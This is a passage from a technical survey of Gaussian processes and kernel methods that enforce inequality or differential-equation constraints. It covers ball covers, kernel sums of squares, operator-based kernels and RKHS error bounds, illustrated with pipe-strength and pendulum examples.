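where λ sets how strongly to penalize rough functions. Each condition compares the length of a vector with a linear expression, which makes this a second-order cone problem, a type that standard software solves to the global optimum. The search takes place in an infinite-dimensional space, but the solution is always a weighted sum of N bumps centred on the measured inputs and M derivative bumps centred on the balls. A solver therefore needs only N + M coefficients, and in the worst case each of its steps takes time proportional to the cube of that number.

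The solver also needs a small numerical correction. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó add about 10⁻⁴ to the diagonal of the matrix that gives the norm. This makes the calculated norm slightly too large, which increases the margin and tightens the constraint, so the guarantee still holds. Agrell's correction, by contrast, slightly loosened the constraint.

### How fine the cover must be

The first pipe example illustrates the downside of requiring the margin. In it, strength falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 2 without rising. The table shows the smallest-norm function that passes through both tests and meets the margin at every centre.

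| Cover of the range 0 to 2 | Slope required at each centre | Predicted strength at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 balls of radius 0.2 | −0.38 or steeper | no solution |
| 20 balls of radius 0.05 | −0.097 or steeper | 0.76 |
| 100 balls of radius 0.01 | −0.019 or steeper | 0.78 |
| Rule at every input, no margin | zero or negative | 0.79 |

Any function through both tests has a norm of at least 1.10, so with five balls its slope would have to be −0.38 or steeper at every centre. Strength would then have to fall by about 0.7 between the tests, but the measured fall is only 0.4. No function can therefore meet these constraints, although many falling curves fit the data. When a model only has to fit the measurements approximately, a coarse cover distorts the fit instead of making the problem impossible to solve.

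Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó show how to measure this distortion without knowing the ideal solution, by solving the problem twice, once with the plain constraint at the centres alone and once with the margin. The plain constraint is too lenient and the margin is too strict, so the ideal solution's objective value lies between the two results. With 20 balls, these values, which are squared norms here, are 1.229 and 1.259. The square root of their difference, 0.17, bounds how far the prediction can be from the ideal one at any input. At x = 1, the prediction is actually about 0.03 from the ideal one.

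Under further conditions, they also prove an upper bound on the distortion, proportional to the square root of η. For a smooth kernel, η shrinks in proportion to the radius of the balls, so halving the bound requires a quarter of the radius. This takes about four times as many balls with one input, and about a thousand times as many with five.

The number of inputs is the main obstacle, as it was for grids of knots. If each of five inputs has a range of length 2, covering the space with cubes that extend 0.1 from the centre in each direction takes 100,000 cubes. The corners of each cube are 0.22 from its centre, so the margin for non-negativity also more than doubles, to 0.22 times the norm.

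The range of inputs must also be finite, because every function in the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel tends to zero far from the data and so cannot stay above a fixed positive lower bound over an infinite range.

Some newer work avoids the margin by accepting a weaker result. *Sample-Based Consistency in Infinite-Dimensional Conic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a theory of convergence as the number of samples grows, which covers least-squares regression with an inequality constraint. The margin, by contrast, gives a guarantee for the cover that a user actually has. *A conic optimization framework for shape-constrained functional regression analysis* (2026) estimates a surface that links one curve to another. The method constrains the surface along a finite set of lines through its knots, which, according to the paper, cannot guarantee the shape everywhere in the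 general case.

*Handling Hard Affine SDP Shape Constraints in RKHSs* (2021) extends the hard guarantee to conditions on matrices. One example is joint convexity in several inputs, which depends on the whole matrix of second derivatives.

### Quantiles, food spending and aircraft

Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó first tested how often an unconstrained kernel model violates a constraint that the true function satisfies. They took 30 points from the curve y = x² between −2 and 2, added noise, and checked whether the fitted curve increased between x = 0 and x = 2. Over 1,000 repetitions at each noise level, the constrained model had no violations, while the typical unconstrained fit violated the constraint even when the noise was very low, and its violations grew quickly as the noise increased.

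The main experiments estimate quantiles. For example, the 0.9 quantile of pipe strength at a given depth is the value that 90% of pipes at that depth fall below. If a model learns several quantile curves separately, the curves can cross, which would mean that fewer pipes fall below the 0.9 quantile than below the 0.7 quantile. The hard constraint is that the gap between neighbouring curves never becomes negative.

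The method was compared with an existing one that only discourages crossing, using five quantiles on nine public datasets. The table shows the average test loss over twenty random splits, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Inputs | Examples | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engel | 1 | 235 | 48 ± 8 | 53 ± 9 |
| GAGurine | 1 | 314 | 61 ± 7 | 65 ± 6 |
| geyser | 1 | 299 | 105 ± 7 | 108 ± 3 |
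| mcycle | 1 | 133 | 66 ± 9 | 62 ± 5 |
| ftcollinssnow | 1 | 93 | 154 ± 16 | 148 ± 13 |
| CobarOre | 2 | 38 | 159 ± 24 | 151 ± 17 |
| topo | 2 | 52 | 69 ± 18 | 62 ± 14 |
| caution | 2 | 100 | 88 ± 17 | 98 ± 22 |
| ufc | 3 | 372 | 81 ± 4 | 87 ± 6 |

The hard constraint had a lower average loss on four datasets and a higher one on five, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between splits. The guarantee therefore neither improved accuracy nor reduced it much. The hard constraint did most clearly worse on ufc, the only dataset with three inputs. To keep each run under a minute, the researchers added fewer than 100 centres, or fewer than five along each input dimension. This coarse cover may explain part of the worse result.

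Another experiment used the engel data, which record the income and food spending of 235 households. Engel's law holds that spending on food rises with income, but at a decreasing rate, so the curves had to be increasing and concave, and they could not cross. The cover used the measured incomes as centres and needed only 15 others. Without the concavity constraint, some curves crossed just outside the range of the data, where the guarantee did not apply. Adding the constraint made this less of a problem.

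Engel's law is an economic regularity that might not hold for a particular group of households. *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests For Shape Constraints* (2025) uses an RKHS to test such assumptions against data.

The largest experiment used 15,657 radar measurements from more than 300 flights between Paris and Toulouse. The quantile curves of altitude during take-off had to rise with time and never cross, and together they gave the range of normal altitudes at each moment. The quantile experiments took between a few seconds and a few minutes on a laptop.

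### Functions that cannot be negative

A cover becomes unnecessary if the formula for the function rules out negative values. Marteau-Ferey, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Non-parametric Models for Non-negative Functions*, use the form

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ k(x, xᵢ) k(x, xⱼ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the measured inputs, and the n × n matrix B is positive semidefinite. This means that B is symmetric and that zᵀBz is at least zero for every list of numbers z. The kernel values k(x, x₁) to k(x, xₙ) are one such list, so f(x) is at least zero at every x.

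If the two measured inputs are 0 and 2, and B has ones on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere, the formula becomes (k(x, 0) − k(x, 2))², which is zero at x = 1 and positive everywhere else. For any positive semidefinite matrix, the function can be written as a sum of squares like this one, which is why the method is called kernel sums of squares.

Simpler ways to keep a function non-negative have drawbacks that a sum of squares avoids. A sum of bumps with non-negative weights cannot represent a peak narrower than the kernel, because no bump can cancel part of another. The exponential of an ordinary kernel function is always positive, but the fitting problem usually stops being convex, so a solver may return an answer that is not the best one. In a sum of squares, B can have negative entries off its diagonal, which allows cancellation. The function is also linear in B, so the fitting problem is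 convex if the loss is. With a suitable kernel, these sums can approximate any continuous non-negative function as closely as desired.

Marteau-Ferey and colleagues start from a matrix A that acts on the kernel's whole feature space and may be infinite. They prove that if training suitably penalizes the size of A, an optimal A reduces to the n × n matrix B. For 1,000 measurements, B has 500,500 distinct entries, but with a convex loss, an equivalent problem has only 1,000 unknowns. Each step of solving it takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of measurements, regardless of the number of inputs. By contrast, Marteau-Ferey and colleagues consider it infeasible to enforce non-negativity on a fine grid with four or more inputs.

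The form guarantees a sign, so to model a monotone function we must apply it to the slope. In the pipe example, one term is enough. We set the slope to −0.268 × k(x, 1)², choosing the constant to match the two tests. Integrating from x = 0 gives a strength of 0.8 at x = 1 and 0.6 at x = 2. It gives 1.04 at x = −3, the much shallower defect for which the unconstrained GP predicted 0.01. Strength falls with depth along the entire line, without restricting x to a finite range.

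This approach is harder to use with several inputs. Each slope needs its own sum of squares, and the slopes must all belong to the same function, which adds another condition at every point. A ball cover handles monotonicity in several inputs directly, as long as the number of inputs is small enough.

The guarantee also depends on where the sum of squares appears. *Sampling-Based Global Optimal Control and Estimation via Semidefinite Programming* (2025) estimates the minimum of a function g that it can evaluate only at sampled points. It looks for the largest number c for which g − c equals a sum of squares at those points. The sum of squares is non-negative everywhere, but g − c can still fall below zero between samples, so c is not a proven lower bound on g. *KSOS-BO* (2026) uses the same technique to choose the next experiment in an optimization, and describes it as a relaxation whose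 quality depends on the kernel and on the number and placement of the samples.

Checking whether a general function is ever negative is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, which makes sampling tempting. *Learning Markov Processes as Sum-of-Square Forms for Analytical Belief Propagation* (2026) avoids the check by modelling a probability density, which can never be negative, as a sum of squares. This guarantees that the model is non-negative at every input. The form is sufficient but not necessary, since some non-negative functions cannot be written as a sum of squares of the chosen basis functions.

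Two other papers apply the idea to physical systems and to prediction intervals. *Kernel-based identification of nonlinear port-Hamiltonian systems* (2026) learns models that describe a system by the energy it stores and exchanges. One part of such a model must be non-negative in every state, which is not guaranteed for an arbitrary function from an RKHS. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) uses sums of squares to construct intervals that can extend further on one side of a prediction than on the other.

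### The most probable function is the smoothest

The ball cover produces a function of small RKHS norm that satisfies a constraint, while a constrained GP produces a distribution over functions that satisfy it. Kimeldorf and Wahba showed in 1970 that, without constraints, the smallest-norm function through exact data is the GP's posterior mean. Bay, Grammont and Maatouk (2016), in *Generalization of the Kimeldorf-Wahba correspondence for constrained interpolation*, proved that with inequality constraints it is the posterior mode, or most probable function, and generally not the mean.

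The proof begins with a finite-basis GP made of hat functions. Its coefficients are Gaussian, so the probability density of a function h is proportional to exp(−½‖h‖²), where ‖·‖ is the finite model's norm. The most probable function is therefore the one with the smallest norm, and this remains true among the functions left after truncation.

A full GP has no such density, because its space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. Bay and colleagues therefore define its mode as the limit of the finite models' modes as the knots get closer together. They prove that for bounds, monotonicity and convexity this limit exists, does not depend on how the knots are placed, and equals the smallest-norm function in the RKHS that fits the data and satisfies the constraint. *Constrained Optimal Smoothing and Bayesian Estimation* (2021) covers the corresponding smoothing problem, in which the curve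 need not pass exactly through noisy data.

The pipe example shows the difference between the mode and the mean. In the model with three knots, truncation lowered the mean strength at x = 1 from 0.855 to 0.80 but did not move the peak, so the mode is still 0.855. With more knots, the model can represent the slight rise just after x = 0 in the smoothest curve through the two tests. This rise breaks the rule, so the mode at x = 1 moves towards 0.79, the value in the last row of the table of ball covers.

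Bay and colleagues found the same pattern in a numerical example with four data points and a lower bound of −25. With an upper bound of 20, the unconstrained mean went outside the bounds. With an upper bound of 30, it stayed within them and coincided with the mode. The constrained mean still differed, because the upper bound excluded some curves that rose above it. With an upper bound of 60, the constraint had no noticeable effect, and the unconstrained mean, the mode and the constrained mean coincided.

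### One function or a distribution

When the data are exact and the balls are small, the ball cover therefore approximates the mode of a constrained GP without sampling. For someone who needs a single curve guaranteed to satisfy a constraint, the ball cover takes less computation, and its curve is optimal in a well-defined sense.

The smallest-norm curve gives no measure of uncertainty, which is essential in a model for high-risk decisions, according to DNV's position paper. Suppose a pipe with a defect of depth x = 1 must bear a load of 0.7. The curve predicts a strength of 0.79, which looks safe. The three-knot GP has a similar mean, 0.80, but gives a 24% probability that the strength is below 0.7, though that figure depends on the kernel and on having only three knots.

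Quantile curves do not fill this gap, because they describe how much individual pipes with the same defect differ from one another. A GP's credible interval for the function describes how uncertain the curve itself is when there are few tests. With only two tests, an engineer could draw five quantile curves that never cross and still have no indication of how wrong all five might be.

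## Gaussian processes that satisfy a differential equation exactly

If engineers know that a quantity obeys a linear differential equation, they can often choose a GP kernel for which every sampled function solves the equation at every input. The posterior stays Gaussian, and the ordinary formulas for its mean and variance still apply. The constrained GPs described so far need sampling because their inequality constraints make the posterior non-Gaussian.

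### A flow with no sources

Suppose water moves in a thin horizontal layer. At each point (x, y) its velocity has two components, f₁ in the x direction and f₂ in the y direction. If no water enters or leaves the layer from above or below, as much water flows out of any small square as flows in, so

∂f₁/∂x + ∂f₂/∂y = 0

To build this rule into the model, we put an ordinary GP on a single function g and define the flow as

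f₁ = ∂g/∂y, f₂ = −∂g/∂x

The left-hand side of the rule is now ∂²g/∂x∂y − ∂²g/∂y∂x, which is zero for every smooth g because the order of differentiation makes no difference. For example, g = x²y gives the flow (x², −2xy). The first component changes with x at the rate 2x and the second changes with y at the rate −2x, so the rates add to zero.

The kernel for the flow comes from differentiating the kernel of g once in each argument. Let g have the squared-exponential kernel with η = ρ = 1, so that k = exp(−(a² + b²)/2), where a = x − x′ and b = y − y′. With a prime marking the flow at (x′, y′), the covariances are

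cov(f₁, f₁′) = ∂²k/∂y∂y′ = (1 − b²)k

cov(f₂, f₂′) = ∂²k/∂x∂x′ = (1 − a²)k

cov(f₁, f₂′) = −∂²k/∂y∂x′ = abk

Suppose one exact measurement at the origin gives a rightward flow of (1, 0). The table compares the mean prediction at two other points with that of a model that uses an independent GP with kernel k for each component.

| Point | Source-free model | Independent components |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0.37) | (0.37, 0) |
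| (0, 2) | (−0.41, 0) | (0.14, 0) |

The source-free model predicts that the water flows back at (0, 2). The source-free rule alone does not imply this, since a uniform flow of (1, 0) has no sources either. The return current also depends on the prior, under which the mean of g fades to zero far from the data. The standard deviation of f₁ at (0, 2) is 0.91, so the prediction there is very uncertain.

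By the divergence theorem, the net flow through a closed curve equals the total of ∂f₁/∂x + ∂f₂/∂y over the enclosed area, so it is zero. This is true of the mean prediction and of every sampled function, however far the curve is from any measurement. If an engineer knows the total flow through three sides of a rectangle, the flow through the fourth side has only one possible value.

The rule does not limit speed, because multiplying a source-free flow by 1,000 gives another source-free flow. Before any measurements, the model gives a 1.1% probability that the speed at a given point is above 3, and it does not rule out any speed. A speed limit is an inequality, so enforcing one would need the methods for inequalities described earlier.

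### Finding the construction for other equations

*Linearly constrained Gaussian processes*, by Carl Jidling and colleagues, gives a method for other linear equations. The constraint has the form 𝓕f = 0, where 𝓕 is a matrix of operators such as derivatives. The method is to find a second matrix of operators, 𝓖, for which 𝓕𝓖 = 0. Then f = 𝓖g satisfies the constraint for any g, so g can have any sufficiently smooth GP prior.

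To find 𝓖, the recipe starts with a guess that contains unknown numbers. For the flow, each component is a combination of first derivatives of g:

f₁ = p ∂g/∂x + q ∂g/∂y, f₂ = r ∂g/∂x + s ∂g/∂y

Substituting these into the rule gives p ∂²g/∂x² + (q + r) ∂²g/∂x∂y + s ∂²g/∂y² = 0. This holds for every g only if p = s = 0 and r = −q, which gives the construction above up to a constant factor. If a guess allows only zero coefficients, the user adds higher derivatives and tries again.

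The search for a suitable operator may never succeed. For example, the solutions of df/dx = 0 are the constants, but the only differential operator that turns every function g into a constant is the one that turns every function into zero. Jidling and colleagues left open the question of when a suitable underlying function exists.

Lange-Hegermann (2018), in *Algorithmic Linearly Constrained Gaussian Processes*, answered it with a method from algebra. Derivative operators with constant coefficients can be added and multiplied like the variables of a polynomial. Gröbner bases, which extend the elimination method for ordinary linear equations to polynomials, can therefore solve equations between tables of operators. For a system Af = 0, the algorithm has three steps:

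1. Compute a table B whose columns generate every column of operators that A turns into zero.
2. Compute a table A′ whose rows generate every row of operators that turns B into zero.
3. Check whether the rows of A′ are combinations of the rows of A.

If the check succeeds, every smooth solution has the form Bg, and B is a parametrization of the system. With a squared-exponential prior on g, the sampled functions can come as close as desired to any smooth solution. If the check fails, B still produces only solutions, but it misses some. For df/dx = 0, B is zero and A′ is the number 1, so the model contains only f = 0, although every constant function is a solution.

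The check therefore matters for safety. If it fails, a kernel built from B still satisfies the equation but may give no probability to what the real system does.

Lange-Hegermann's largest example is Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, eight equations for ten quantities. The algorithm expresses all ten through four functions, the electric and magnetic potentials. After a single observation of an electric current, the model's mean prediction is a magnetic field that circles the current, as physics requires. Computing a Gröbner basis can take enormously long in the worst case, but the computation depends only on the equations, not the data, and it finished instantly for every example in the paper.

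Coefficients can also vary with time. Lange-Hegermann modelled a machine whose state s responds to an input u according to ds/dt = t³u. Given s(1) = 0 and the values of u = 1/(t⁴ + 1) at 41 times between 1 and 5, the model predicted s(5) = 1.436537, and the true value is 1.436551. The small error comes from knowing u at only 41 times, since the equation itself holds exactly. The model can also infer an input from a desired state. *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes as Linear Model Predictive Controller with Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) applies this kind of model to predictive control.

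### Equations that determine their own solutions

Any differential equation for a single unknown function fails the check, for the same reason that df/dx = 0 does. A system of ordinary differential equations passes only if it is controllable, which roughly means that someone could steer it into any state by choosing its inputs.

*Constraining Gaussian Processes to Systems of Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Besginow and Lange-Hegermann, 2022) removed this restriction for systems with constant coefficients. Its example is a rod with a pendulum hanging from each end. If the pendulums have different lengths, moving the rod in the right way can bring them to any pair of angles. If the lengths are equal, the rod pushes both pendulums identically, so the difference between their angles swings freely and can't be controlled.

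Their method uses the Smith normal form, an algebraic way to rewrite a system as separate equations for new unknown functions. Each new function falls into one of three cases:

- The equation forces the function to be zero, so its kernel is zero.
- No equation applies, so the function is free and gets a squared-exponential kernel.
- The function obeys an equation of its own, whose solutions are built from exponentials, sines, cosines and powers of t.

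In the last case there is no parametrization, so the method uses a kernel that contains exactly those solutions. For df/dt = 0 the kernel is 1, which describes a random constant. For two pendulums of length 1, the difference in angle has the kernel cos(√g (t − t′)), where g here is the acceleration due to gravity. The method then converts the new functions back to the original ones. Besginow and Lange-Hegermann prove that the resulting GP produces only solutions and can approximate all of them.

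Ehrenpreis–Palamodov Gaussian processes handle partial differential equations with constant coefficients by building functions from exponential solutions of the equation. For the heat equation ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x², one such solution is exp(−c²t) cos(cx) for any number c, and a sum of these with random Gaussian weights also solves the equation.

### Boundary conditions

For an ordinary differential equation, a boundary condition fixes values at individual points, so users can enter it as data. A partial differential equation needs conditions along a whole edge, which contains infinitely many points. *Linearly Constrained Gaussian Processes with Boundary Conditions* (Lange-Hegermann, 2020) builds these conditions into the kernel along with the equation. For example, a function that is zero on all four sides of the unit square can be written as x(x − 1)y(y − 1) times an arbitrary smooth function.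 The algorithm then looks for functions that have the forms required by both the equation and the boundary.

One example continues the source-free flow. Water crosses the left and right sides of the unit square at speed 1, and none crosses the top or bottom. The algorithm's result amounts to

g = x(x − 1)y(y − 1)h, f = (1, 0) + (∂g/∂y, −∂g/∂x)

where h has an ordinary GP prior. The added flow has no component across any side, so the boundary conditions hold exactly. The total flow across any vertical line through the square is also exactly 1 in every sampled function, although the speed at a point inside can still take any value.

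The edges must be the zero set of polynomials. If the boundary values are not zero, the user also needs a function that satisfies both the equation and the boundary conditions as the prior mean. The uniform flow (1, 0) was enough here, but Lange-Hegermann notes that finding such a function can be hard.

### Obeying the equation and predicting well

Besginow and Lange-Hegermann compared their exact GP with an ordinary one on three simulated systems: the rod with pendulums of lengths 1 and 2, a heater warming an object, and a system of three connected water tanks, which is not controllable. Each model learned from 25 noisy data points and had to extrapolate to cover the evaluation interval. The table shows how far the mean prediction violated the equations and its root-mean-square error against noiseless data, with the ordinary GP's values in brackets.

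| System | Violation of the equations | Error, training interval | Error, evaluation interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pendulums | 0.000002 (0.06) | 0.060 (0.008) | 0.106 (0.044) |
| Heater | 0.008 (0.218) | 0.006 (0.010) | 0.170 (0.333) |
| Three tanks | 0.000014 (0.040) | 0.023 (0.028) | 0.078 (0.058) |

For the pendulums, the exact GP's violation was about 30,000 times smaller. The remaining violation was mostly numerical error, since even the formula that generated the data had a violation of 0.0000002 with its derivatives estimated the same way. But on the evaluation interval, the exact GP predicted both the pendulums and the tanks less accurately than the ordinary GP.

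Besginow and Lange-Hegermann attribute the pendulum result to how the models behave beyond the data, where both return to their prior mean of zero. In the ordinary GP, each quantity returns to zero separately. This breaks the equations but added little error, because the true motion also happened to approach zero. The exact GP can return to zero only through a motion that satisfies the equations, and this required a large spike in the rod's acceleration that was physically possible but did not happen.

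In some pendulum runs, training produced a model that was close to zero everywhere. The zero function satisfies the equations exactly but does not fit the data.

The heater's violation is larger because two physical constants in its equations were unknown. The exact GP estimated them along with the kernel's settings, with an error of at most 5.3% on noisy data. Its predictions satisfy the equations with the estimated constants, but the violation in the table is calculated with the true ones.

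### Scattered points and penalties

A simpler method adds artificial measurements of the equation holding at chosen points, similar to Agrell's virtual observation points. It works for any linear equation but, like Agrell's method, imposes no constraint between the points.

In the flow example with independent components, the sum ∂f₁/∂x + ∂f₂/∂y has a standard deviation of 1.41 at every point before we observe any data. If we set the sum to zero at two points one length-scale apart, its standard deviation midway between them is still 0.41. Adding more points reduces this, but it also increases computing time and reduces numerical accuracy, just as adding virtual points does.

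Jidling and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated source-free flow with 50 measurements, averaging the errors over 50 repetitions. Adding artificial measurements reduced the error of an ordinary GP only up to a point, and the exact kernel was clearly better. They then used 500 real measurements of a magnetic field inside a building. Here the ordinary GP with artificial measurements was almost as accurate as the exact kernel, but its predictions got worse again with the largest number of artificial measurements, probably because of numerical errors.

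Penalties enforce the equation even more loosely. Physics-informed neural networks, for example, add the violation of the equation at chosen points to the training error. This can be applied to almost any kind of equation, but it is a soft constraint, like the monotonicity hints in Yu's survey, so the trained network may not satisfy the equation exactly even at those points.

### Ghost outputs

Lange-Hegermann's algorithm allows coefficients that vary in space or time but needs a parametrization, while the exact methods that avoid parametrizations need constant coefficients. *Ghost tasking for parametrized Gaussian Processes solving linear differential equations* (Moser, Albert and Ranftl, October 2026) proposes a compromise for systems that neither approach covers, those with varying coefficients and no parametrization.

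The starting point is a widely used method by Raissi and colleagues from 2017. It treats the right-hand side of each equation as an extra output of the model, so a parametrization always exists. The user then conditions these outputs on their known values at chosen points. A system of ten equations in ten unknowns therefore has ten extra outputs, and the model must learn ten underlying functions.

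Moser and colleagues prove that two extra outputs are always enough for systems in which no equation is redundant, and that one is enough for ordinary differential equations with polynomial coefficients. They call the extra outputs ghost tasks because their true value is zero. They add that one would also be enough for partial differential equations with polynomial coefficients if a long-standing conjecture in algebra is true. Researchers recently proved this conjecture with the help of AI in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

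Ghost tasking loses exactness at its last step, when users set the ghost output to zero. The equations hold wherever this output is zero, but in practice users can impose that at only finitely many points. In a test with three equal pendulums on one rod, the ghost output appears as an extra term in the first equation, so the error in that equation between the chosen points equals the remaining ghost output.

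In the pendulum test, the methods also estimated the ratio of gravity to pendulum length, which determines how fast the pendulums swing. With few measurements, ghost tasking had about a tenth of the error of Raissi's method. Setting the ghost to zero at 25 extra points, which required no new measurements, reduced the error by up to five orders of magnitude. Once the rod's motion was fully known, Raissi's method performed as well as basic ghost tasking. Part of the advantage therefore came from treating the rod's motion as one function, whereas Raissi's method used three.

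In a second test, on two coupled quantities carried along by a flow, the methods were about equally accurate, but ghost tasking needed only 132 conditioning points, compared with 242 for Raissi's method. In a third, on magnetic fields in an uneven material, ghost tasking estimated the material's properties much better. Moser and colleagues attribute this to ghost tasking's use of fewer underlying functions, which leaves the model less freedom to compensate for a wrong estimate.

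For partial differential equations, they recommend a faster version that may miss some solutions. In the second experiment it took about 3 seconds, compared with 25 for the complete version. In the third, the complete version was too slow to construct on a laptop. They found no case where the missing solutions mattered, but three experiments cannot rule out an effect in a safety-critical system.

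### Invalid kernels or rounding errors?

A kernel is valid only if no weighted sum of the function's values has a negative variance. Users of kernels built from differential equations often compute small negative variances, especially when the equations' coefficients vary. This raised the question of whether the kernels themselves were invalid, which would make their credible intervals meaningless.

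Moser, Albert and Ranftl (August 2026), in *Resolving positive semi-definiteness in physics-informed kernels for scientific machine learning*, give a simple sufficient condition for positive semi-definiteness. If the operator contains derivatives up to order m, it is enough that the kernel of the underlying function is m times continuously differentiable in each argument. The operator's coefficients can vary and even jump, as long as they are finite. The proof uses the fact that, under this condition, each derivative at a point is an inner product with a fixed function in the RKHS of the original kernel. The variance of any weighted sum is therefore a squared length, which cannot be negative.

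The squared-exponential kernel meets the condition for every m. Moser and colleagues calculated three such kernels at 100 points, for a quantum particle, a diffusion process and a wave. All three calculations gave slightly negative values, but these were smaller than the computer's rounding error. The theorem does not cover sudden jumps in conductivity in the usual equation for heat flow through layered materials, because the conductivity is inside a derivative.

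The usual remedy for rounding errors is to treat the data as slightly noisy, as Agrell did with the virtual observations. With an exact kernel, the mean prediction then fits the data less closely but still satisfies the equation exactly. This is because the mean prediction is still a weighted sum of solutions, and any weighted sum of solutions to a linear equation with zero on its right-hand side is also a solution.

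### Nonlinear equations

That last property fails for nonlinear equations, so the exact constructions fail too. For example, the force that pulls a pendulum back depends on the sine of its angle, and since sin 2θ is not 2 sin θ, doubling a solution does not give another solution. A GP allows deviations from its mean to be scaled by any amount, so all its samples can satisfy an equation only if the scaled versions are also solutions, which they generally are not when the equation is nonlinear.

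The pendulum experiments avoided the problem by replacing sin θ with θ. This overstates the force by 0.5% at an angle of 10 degrees and by 21% at 60 degrees. The GP satisfies the simplified equation exactly at any angle, so its guarantee cannot be used to detect when the simplification becomes poor.

For the full equation, users must rely on approximate methods such as the steep penalties of Moss and colleagues. *A unified perspective of Gaussian process approximation for differential equations* (Guo, July 2026) places many of these methods in one Bayesian framework. The framework gives the unknown solution u a GP prior and treats two things as data, noisy measurements and statements that the equation holds at chosen points, up to Gaussian noise. It can estimate unknown constants in the equation or predict the solution.

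To keep the calculation Gaussian, Guo estimates u from the measurements with an ordinary GP, then inserts this estimate into the nonlinear term. Suppose a population grows according to du/dt = u(1 − u). If its true size is 0.9 but the first estimate is 0.8, the method steers the model towards a growth rate of 0.16 instead of the correct 0.09. Guo warns that the results may be inaccurate if the first estimate or the assumed noise is wrong, and lists repeated linearization among the alternatives. Equations with many input dimensions remain fundamentally difficult for GPs, and Guo expects that progress will require combining GPs with deep learning.

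## Error bounds from limited smoothness, and their use in control

An upper bound on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm limits how large the solutions of a linear differential equation can be, which the equation alone does not do. Given such a bound, we can calculate how far a prediction can be from the truth at any input. Engineers use these error bounds to decide which machine settings are safe to try.

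### How wrong the smoothest curve can be

Suppose the true function f has a norm of at most Γ, and the measurements are exact. Let s be the smallest-norm function through the measurements, which is also the GP's posterior mean. The error e = f − s is zero at every measured input. The inner product of e with a kernel bump is the value of e at the bump's centre, and s is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the measured inputs, so the inner product of e and s is zero. The two functions are therefore at right angles, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

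‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖e‖²

so the norm of the error is at most √(Γ² − ‖s‖²).

The error at a single input x is the inner product of e with the bump centred on x. Subtracting bumps centred on the measured inputs leaves this product unchanged, because e is zero there. The shortest function we can reach by subtracting them has length P(x), which is the GP's posterior standard deviation for the same kernel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

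|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(Γ² − ‖s‖²)

If Γ = 2, ‖s‖ = 1.6 and P(x) = 0.3, the square root is 1.2 and the error is at most 0.36. Without ‖s‖, which depends on the measured values, the bound would be 0.6. The result builds on 1959 work by Weinberger and Golomb, according to *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025).

In the first pipe example, with exact tests at defect depths 0 and 2, the smoothest curve has a norm of 1.10 and predicts a strength of 0.855 at x = 1, where P is 0.59. With Γ = 1.2, the true strength there lies between 0.58 and 1.13. With Γ = 1.5 the range is 0.25 to 1.46, and with Γ = 3 it is −0.80 to 2.51. The rule that strength never rises with depth gave a range of 0.6 to 1 and did not require an engineer to choose a number.

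The tests can show that a ceiling Γ on the norm is too low, but not that it is high enough. No function of norm 1 or less passes through both results, so Γ = 1 is too low. Functions of arbitrarily large norm do pass through both, because we can add a wiggle of any height between the tests without changing the values at the tested points.

### Measurements with errors

Now suppose each strength test may be off by up to 0.05, and we fit the GP with a noise setting of σ = 0.05. The prediction at x = 1 gives each test a weight of 0.533, so the test errors can shift it by at most 0.05. With Γ = 1.5, the lack of tests near x = 1 can add up to 1.5 × 0.593 = 0.89. (We can no longer subtract ‖s‖², because a curve that fits the noisy results may have to be rougher than the true one.) The prediction is therefore wrong by at most 0.94.

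This bound is certain if Γ and the noise limit are right, but it is wider than necessary. It combines the worst function with the worst test errors, even if the two together could not have produced the observed results. Lahr and colleagues avoid this by considering only combinations that fit the data. They assume a limit W² on the sum of the squared test errors, and show that for every σ above zero

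|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ √v(x) × √(Γ² + W²/σ² − yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y)

where m and v are the GP's posterior mean and variance with noise variance σ². Here σ is not an estimate of the noise. Every value gives a valid bound, so a computer can look for the value that gives the tightest one and stop whenever it likes. The search is separate for the upper and lower limits at each input. Lahr and colleagues prove that the best values of σ give the tightest limits possible under these assumptions.

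In the pipe example, W² is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. With σ = 0.05, the bound puts the strength at x = 1 between −0.18 and 1.89. The best values of σ put it between 0.16 and 1.47, and this second range is only slightly wider than the one for exact tests. The bound also holds for a gauge that always reads too high, because it does not require the errors to be independent or to average zero.

Limiting each error separately is a stronger assumption than limiting their total, so it can give tighter bounds. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) computes the best possible bounds for this case by convex optimization. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases and allows several outputs with linked errors. Its test problem was inspired by a quadrotor drone, with wind that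 could disturb the measurements eight times as much horizontally as vertically. The table gives averages for 1,000 simulated measurements. The excess is the distance from the best possible bound, scaled by the uncertainty before any data.

| Method | What it uses about the wind | Excess | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimization | limit depends on direction | 0.00 | 303 s |
| New bound, 100 steps of improvement | limit depends on direction | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
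| Earlier optimal bound | one limit for all directions | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Earlier closed formula | one limit for all directions | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

The new bound was valid after every step but had not fully converged after 100. With 100 measurements, it reached the optimum almost exactly.

### Random errors

With Gaussian errors in the data, a bound can hold only with high probability. Here the errors are random and the function is fixed, so a 99% bound holds at all inputs simultaneously in at least 99% of repetitions of the tests. A credible interval instead treats the function as random.

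Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a formula that follows from a 2013 thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. The error is at most β√v(x) with probability 1 − δ, where

β = Γ + (R/σ) √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

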